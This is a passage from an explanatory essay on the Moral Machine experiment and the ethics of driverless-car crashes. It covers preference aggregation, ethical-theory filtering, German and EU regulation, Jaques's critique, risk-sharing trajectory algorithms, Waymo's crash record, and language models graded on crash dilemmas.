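A separate majority vote on every crash would be worse for the minority, because a united two-thirds would win every time. The result also depends on all the arrows being the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a plain average without equalizing the lengths, and in their model a user whose choices follow the features more consistently has a longer arrow. If the minority's arrows were twice as long as the majority's in the 90-degree example, the minority would win half of the disputes.

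The argument so far assumes that everyone answers honestly. If people exaggerate to pull the average toward their own view, the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel out the minority's exaggeration. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the contest has a stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its answers alone. For a one-third minority, a stable outcome exists only if the angle between the two groups' preferences is less than 150 degrees. Users of the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, since no car was going to follow their answers. They would have a reason if a regulator announced that it would turn the answers into a rule.

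One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. The minority would then get its way in a third of the disputes, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences, but chance would decide who lives and dies. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting method can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and recommend that people also discuss those values.

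A system can also be fair to minority opinions without being fair to the people a car might hit. If a third of voters favor executives over homeless people, a proportional system decides a third of the disputes their way, which leaves homeless people worse off than under majority rule.

### Testing preferences against ethical theory

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane agree with Harris that some preferences should have no influence, but they do not think philosophers can decide without the public. Ethical theories disagree about crash dilemmas, so a regulator who wanted to follow one would still have to choose which. The theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also swayed by how a question is framed. Ignoring the public would therefore risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They add that in a democracy, public support is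 itself a reason for a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Their alternative builds on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises both until they agree. In the collective version, the judgments come from the public. Researchers first screen the data for bias, poor sampling and effects of wording. Policymakers, advised by ethicists, other experts and citizens, then check which remaining preferences fit serious ethical theories. They give a preference more weight in policy when more theories support it.

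Savulescu and colleagues apply three ethical theories to the Moral Machine's results. Utilitarianism favors whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in Rawls's version, favors the rule people would choose if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. The Kantian approach, as they apply it, forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others, which on one reading means giving everyone an equal chance of being saved.

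| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian equal chances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | For | Probably for, if the age gap is large | Against | Needs more deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Reject |

The contractualist case for saving more lives compares each person's chances of survival. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) imagines a rescuer who can reach either a lifeboat with one sailor or one with five. A sailor who does not know which boat they are in has a five-in-six chance of survival if the rescuer goes to the larger group, but only a one-in-two chance if the rescuer tosses a coin. In a survey that Savulescu cites, 107 of 109 people would save five over one. People agree less when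 the numbers are closer, as Bodenschatz and colleagues found when the choice was between one pedestrian and two.

Even Harris does not treat people of all ages alike. In his work on health care, he argues that people have an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have had a "fair innings", which he originally set at about 70 years. A doctor following this rule would treat a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old equally but could put either ahead of an 80-year-old. Savulescu argues that utilitarianism, contractualism and public opinion all favor the 20-year-old over the 60-year-old, because the younger person has more life ahead. He does not consider this argument conclusive, and notes that some East Asian societies show no preference for the young.

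The method at least makes the moral filter explicit. Preferences for one's own ethnic group or for one sex fail because no reasonable theory supports them. But Savulescu and colleagues apply their own screening step too leniently. They accept the Moral Machine's data as robust, partly on the ground that users who saw only pictures answered like those who read descriptions, although the Moral Machine team had found larger effects among people who opened the text. They also do not consider that many people choose equal treatment when a survey offers it.

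This matters most for age. Savulescu and colleagues want public opinion to carry the most weight where reasonable theories disagree, and age is the only one of the three preferences in the table that they leave open. The public's answers about age also change the most with the wording of the question.

### What rule-makers have done

In 2017, before the Moral Machine's results came out, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life, as the Moral Machine's users did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also bars the people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who are not involved. Awad and colleagues find no clear position in Rule 9 on saving the many at the expense of the few, but say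 that it leaves the possibility open.

The German parliament made the ban on using personal characteristics binding in 2021. Its law on autonomous driving requires cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report by a European Commission expert group, considers a car's behavior in an unavoidable crash ethical if it results from the way the car distributes risk in all its driving. That distribution should aim to make roads safer and treat different kinds of road users more equally. The group doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in such a crash. It did not recommend ranking victims by public preference, although its chair, Jean-François Bonnefon,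 was one of the three researchers who planned the Moral Machine.

In 2022 the European Union adopted technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426). Like the German law, they forbid weighing human lives by personal characteristics. They also forbid protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. The Moral Machine's users had been almost evenly split on whether to favor the people inside.

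## Is a single crash the right question to ask?

A rule for driverless cars would apply to every crash they might have, but each Moral Machine scene shows only one. The ethicist Abby Everett Jaques argues in *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster* (2019) that this makes the experiment a bad guide to writing rules, because a choice that seems acceptable in one crash may have terrible effects when every car makes it.

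### From bad categories to bad rules

Jaques begins with the characters that stand for social value, such as doctors, executives, homeless people and criminals, and argues that these labels reveal little about anyone's worth. Many homeless people are combat veterans, and a "criminal" could be a mass murderer or someone with a marijuana conviction. Larry Nassar was a doctor who molested hundreds of young gymnasts. A car could not detect these differences from the road, and nobody can calculate a person's value to society anyway, because it depends on everything that follows from their actions. For example, a kind young doctor might save the life of a man who becomes the next Hitler.

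Jaques argues that users who are told only about features such as fitness or homelessness will choose arbitrarily or from prejudice. In her view, the website therefore did more than record biases people already had, because presenting these features as the difference between two groups suggested that they matter. She overstates how little else users had to go on, since the scenes also varied the car's course and the crossing signal.

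Jaques's main objection would remain even if the website dropped all these labels. In her words, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." People who decide what to do in one crash don't have to consider what happens when every car does the same. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a series of fair transactions can add up to a disaster. Jaques would instead ask what kind of world a rule would create, and who would gain and lose in it.

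Jaques tries this on three rules. If cars spare children at the expense of old people, children can run around safely in a supermarket parking lot while cars swerve into the old, who lose access to public places. If cars swerve onto the sidewalk to avoid people in the road, the road becomes the safer place to walk. If cars protect only pedestrians who cross legally, the penalty for jaywalking is death. She adds that in places like Manhattan, people who never jaywalk might never get across the street.

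Thinking about the whole system also brings up options the website left out. A city can build more crosswalks, keep the view around them clear, and put up guardrails to stop people from crossing elsewhere, so that cars seldom meet a pedestrian they can't stop for. For the crashes that remain, Jaques suggests the right rule may leave the outcome to chance, because it seems unfair to legislate winners and losers when so much depends on luck.

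### Would a rule for rare crashes change daily life?

A car at parking-lot speed can usually brake in time, so a rule for unavoidable crashes would rarely apply there, but the parking-lot example assumes that cars often have to hit someone. The robotaxi company Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, or about one every 39 million miles. Even if all seven had forced a choice between a child and an old person, a rule favoring children could have changed only seven outcomes. That effect is too small to keep old people at home or lead pedestrians to step into the road.

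The "death penalty" comparison is also misleading. The rule would apply only when the car cannot avoid hitting someone, and sparing the jaywalker may then mean killing a person who obeyed the signal.

Part of the argument holds even if such crashes are rare. A law that ranked old people's lives below others' would demean them even if no car ever acted on it. Cars might also apply the same preference in normal driving, where a fleet that always gave children more room than old people would shift a little risk onto old people on every trip.

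Jaques also expects people to answer differently when they think about rules. Participants who answered Bigman and Gray's forced-choice questions considered how cars should be programmed, and they still favored the same sides as the Moral Machine's users. Mentioning a policy is probably not enough to change people's answers. But this only partly tests Jaques's claim, because Bigman and Gray didn't ask participants to imagine a city where every car followed the rule.

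The Moral Machine team does not appear to have published a direct reply to Jaques. It has answered several related criticisms.

### The team's defense of simple and improbable crashes

One criticism is that the dilemmas are too simple, since a real car has more than two options and the outcome of each is uncertain. Awad and colleagues reply in their 2020 article that they simplified on purpose, as in any controlled experiment, because a realistic crash has so many contributing factors that the answers would apply only to that crash. They also deliberately left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely, although they call safe driving and appropriate speed critically important to the wider debate.

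This is a good defense of the dilemmas as a way to find out which features influence people, but it does not show that their answers hold when outcomes are uncertain. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

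The Moral Machine also cannot show how to choose between unequal risks, as an article in The Conversation points out. Suppose a car must accept either a 10% chance of killing a child or a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Someone who multiplies each chance by how bad the death would be should protect the child only if the child's death is more than five times as bad. The experiment's average effects do not provide that ratio, because they do not measure how strongly people hold a preference.

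The Moral Machine team concedes that the crashes in its scenarios are extremely improbable. A car must be going too fast near a crossing when its brakes fail, it must have no other way to stop, and the pedestrians must stand still. But the few driverless-car crashes so far have received massive media coverage, and the team argues that a single real crash dilemma could badly damage public trust. This gives companies and regulators a reason to have an answer ready, but it doesn't support any particular answer.

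The team accepts that carmakers should concentrate on safety rather than philosophy, and says this is why social scientists should study the dilemmas for them. Leaving the work to social scientists saves engineers' time but does not address the wider worry about where the public's attention goes. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the focus on trolley problems has blinded experts to design choices that matter far more morally. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, summarizes a similar complaint by Hubert Etienne, who thinks the experiment drew attention away from surveillance and terrorist hacking.

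The death of Elaine Herzberg supports Roff's point. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed her as she walked her bicycle in the street. LaCroix (2022) reports in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object, and made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The software's design had left jaywalkers less protected even though the car did not choose between victims, and nobody had asked the public whether jaywalkers should have less protection.

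### The statistical trolley problem

The team's better answer to the objection that such dilemmas are improbable is that ordinary driving involves tiny versions of the same trade-offs. A car traveling between a truck and a cyclist must leave some room on each side, and moving away from the truck may make its passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. The difference on one trip is negligible, but over millions of miles it affects who dies. Awad and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

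In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs for driverless cars would each reduce the total to 20 deaths, but with very different victims.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Fall in passenger deaths | Fall in cyclist deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | | |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 81% | 75% |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 99% | 5% |

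Both programs save 80 lives, so a preference for saving more lives gives no reason to choose one over the other. Both also leave each group safer than before. B saves 14 more passengers than A but kills 14 more cyclists.

Program A is fairer if both groups should share in the improvement. A proportional split would be 16 passenger deaths and 4 cyclist deaths, an 80% fall for each group. A standard of equal deaths would instead require ten in each group, while equal risk per mile would depend on how far each group travels, which the example does not specify. B has a commercial advantage because the people who buy cars also ride in them. If B killed 17 cyclists instead of 19, it would save more lives overall than A but still kill 12 more cyclists.

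Jaques's question about the world a rule creates is easier to apply here than to rare crashes. Under B, people could make themselves much safer by switching from a bicycle to a car, so a choice about lane position might gradually lead people to stop cycling. The Moral Machine offers little guidance on this because it had no cyclists and its users only slightly favored pedestrians over passengers. The team agrees that its data do not solve the statistical problem and considers them a starting point for studying it.

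### How a car could share out risk

Some engineers have already turned ideas about fair risk into software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that generates many possible paths for the car and estimates each road user's risk on each path. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. The harm estimate depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or gender.

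The program rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. It then compares the remaining paths on comfort, progress and risk. The risk score combines the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer. It gives less weight to risks faced by people who caused the danger.

Suppose one path exposes a passenger to a risk of 2 in a million and a cyclist to 8 in a million, while another exposes them to 5 and 6. A car that minimized only average risk would take the first path, where the average is 5 rather than 5.5. But the gap between the two people's risks is 6 on the first path and 1 on the second. If the car instead minimizes the sum of the average and the gap, weighted equally, the scores are 11 and 6.5, and it takes the second path. It accepts slightly more total risk to share the risk more evenly. How much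 more it should accept depends on the weights given to the average and the gap, and choosing those weights is a moral decision.

The discount is relevant to Jaques's jaywalking case. When pedestrians break a traffic rule, the program always counts some of their risk in the average, but not all of it, and increasing their risk is not a goal in itself. This is much milder than a death penalty, but it still gives rule-breakers less protection. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount to future research and public deliberation.

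Later projects develop the same idea. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) penalizes both total and unequal risk, and contrasts this with a "selfish" mode that considers only the risk to the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds that risk can look different to each road user. Overtaking a slower vehicle and cutting in may be objectively safe but still make the people in that vehicle feel endangered.

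Researchers can also ask the public about risk directly. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people in Germany a driverless car traveling between two other road users. Participants could move it to any of 99 positions. The middle position made a collision least likely, but any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by roughly two positions for each extra passenger. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to reduce the number of deaths if one happened.

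Krügel and Uhl's participants did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car, even though this increased their own risk. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly identified the middle as the safest position for the car, so confusion probably does not explain the result. The result contrasts with the 2016 surveys, in which people were reluctant to buy cars that might sacrifice them. Accepting a slightly higher risk may be easier than accepting certain death. But the participants were not choosing a car to buy, and their answers were stated preferences.

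### What has happened on the road

Everyday driving already moves risk from one person to another. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Yielding protected the pedestrian but exposed the people in both vehicles to a rear-end collision.

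Other crashes in 2026 did not involve a choice of victims either:

- In Los Angeles in July, a car hit a woman pushing a cart, then swerved into oncoming traffic and struck a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).
- In Miami Beach the same month, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo that had stopped. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report to federal regulators.
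- In Los Angeles in September, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo that was slowing down to yield, according to another company report in The Machine Record.

None of these accounts describes a crash dilemma. A driverless car may still have faced one, since there are only a few reports, and they describe how the vehicles moved but not which alternatives the software rejected.

The overall record is better evidence of how driverless cars distribute risk. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than human drivers have over the same distance. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Cyclists therefore share in the safety gains, whereas in program B they gained almost nothing.

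People in other vehicles may have gained less than Waymo's own passengers. Airbags went off in Waymo's cars 95% less often than in the human-driven cars used for comparison, but crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were only 82% less common. This does not show that Waymo's cars shift risk to others. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the company's injury crashes, and in some of them, as in Denver, the other driver was at fault.

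The figures come from the company and exclude freeways. Analysts caution that the cars travel only on city streets mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results may not carry over to other roads.

### Using crash dilemmas to grade language models

Researchers now also put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They calculate a model's nine average effects and measure their overall distance from the human averages of 2018. Takemoto found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced this distance by about 21%. He describes the trend as the emergence of "more reliable moral judgment".

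Bin Ahmad and Takemoto's earlier study of 52 models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), found that many showed the same preferences as people, but more strongly. Versions of GPT-4 had average effects above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Their effect for sparing women over men was 0.4, compared with about 0.1 among people. Even so, one version came closest of all the models to the human averages, at a distance of 0.6.

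A model that matches human preferences more closely is not necessarily more ethical. Suppose a model ignored age, sex, fitness and status, as German law requires of driverless cars, and matched people exactly on the other five effects. Its distance from the human averages would be √(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or 0.63, slightly larger than GPT-4's. The model could reduce this distance to 0.53 by favoring executives over homeless people as strongly as the website's users did.

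LaCroix objects to this way of grading because a benchmark needs correct answers, and a moral dilemma has none by design. Philosophers use dilemmas to vary one detail at a time and look for what explains the change in people's intuitions. Philippa Foot devised the original trolley case to examine the ethics of abortion. A score based on survey answers measures how closely a machine agrees with people on average. LaCroix worries that companies could use such scores to advertise their products as ethical.

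Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that public agreement is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts that the data suit that purpose, but says researchers often present agreement as if it were ethics. This criticism only partly applies to Takemoto, who states that the dilemmas have no objectively correct answer and that he measures alignment with human preferences. It applies more clearly to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which takes a small model's 77% accuracy on Moral Machine scenarios as evidence of "moral competence". The researchers also located a bias against criminals inside the model and suggested ways to remove it, but removing it would probably make the model worse at predicting users' choices.

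*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* uses the Moral Machine's country-level results to assess robots in dilemmas where nobody dies, although the website's users answered only questions about fatal crashes.

Crash dilemmas can still test whether a model is consistent, because a consistency test does not require a correct answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) presented the same scenes in 16 slightly different formats, for instance by labeling the options A and B instead of Case 1 and Case 2. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.61% of scenes. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better. Oh and Demberg also tried scenes in which one outcome killed people and the other killed nobody. These scenes have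 a correct answer, and the models' accuracy was high across the formats.
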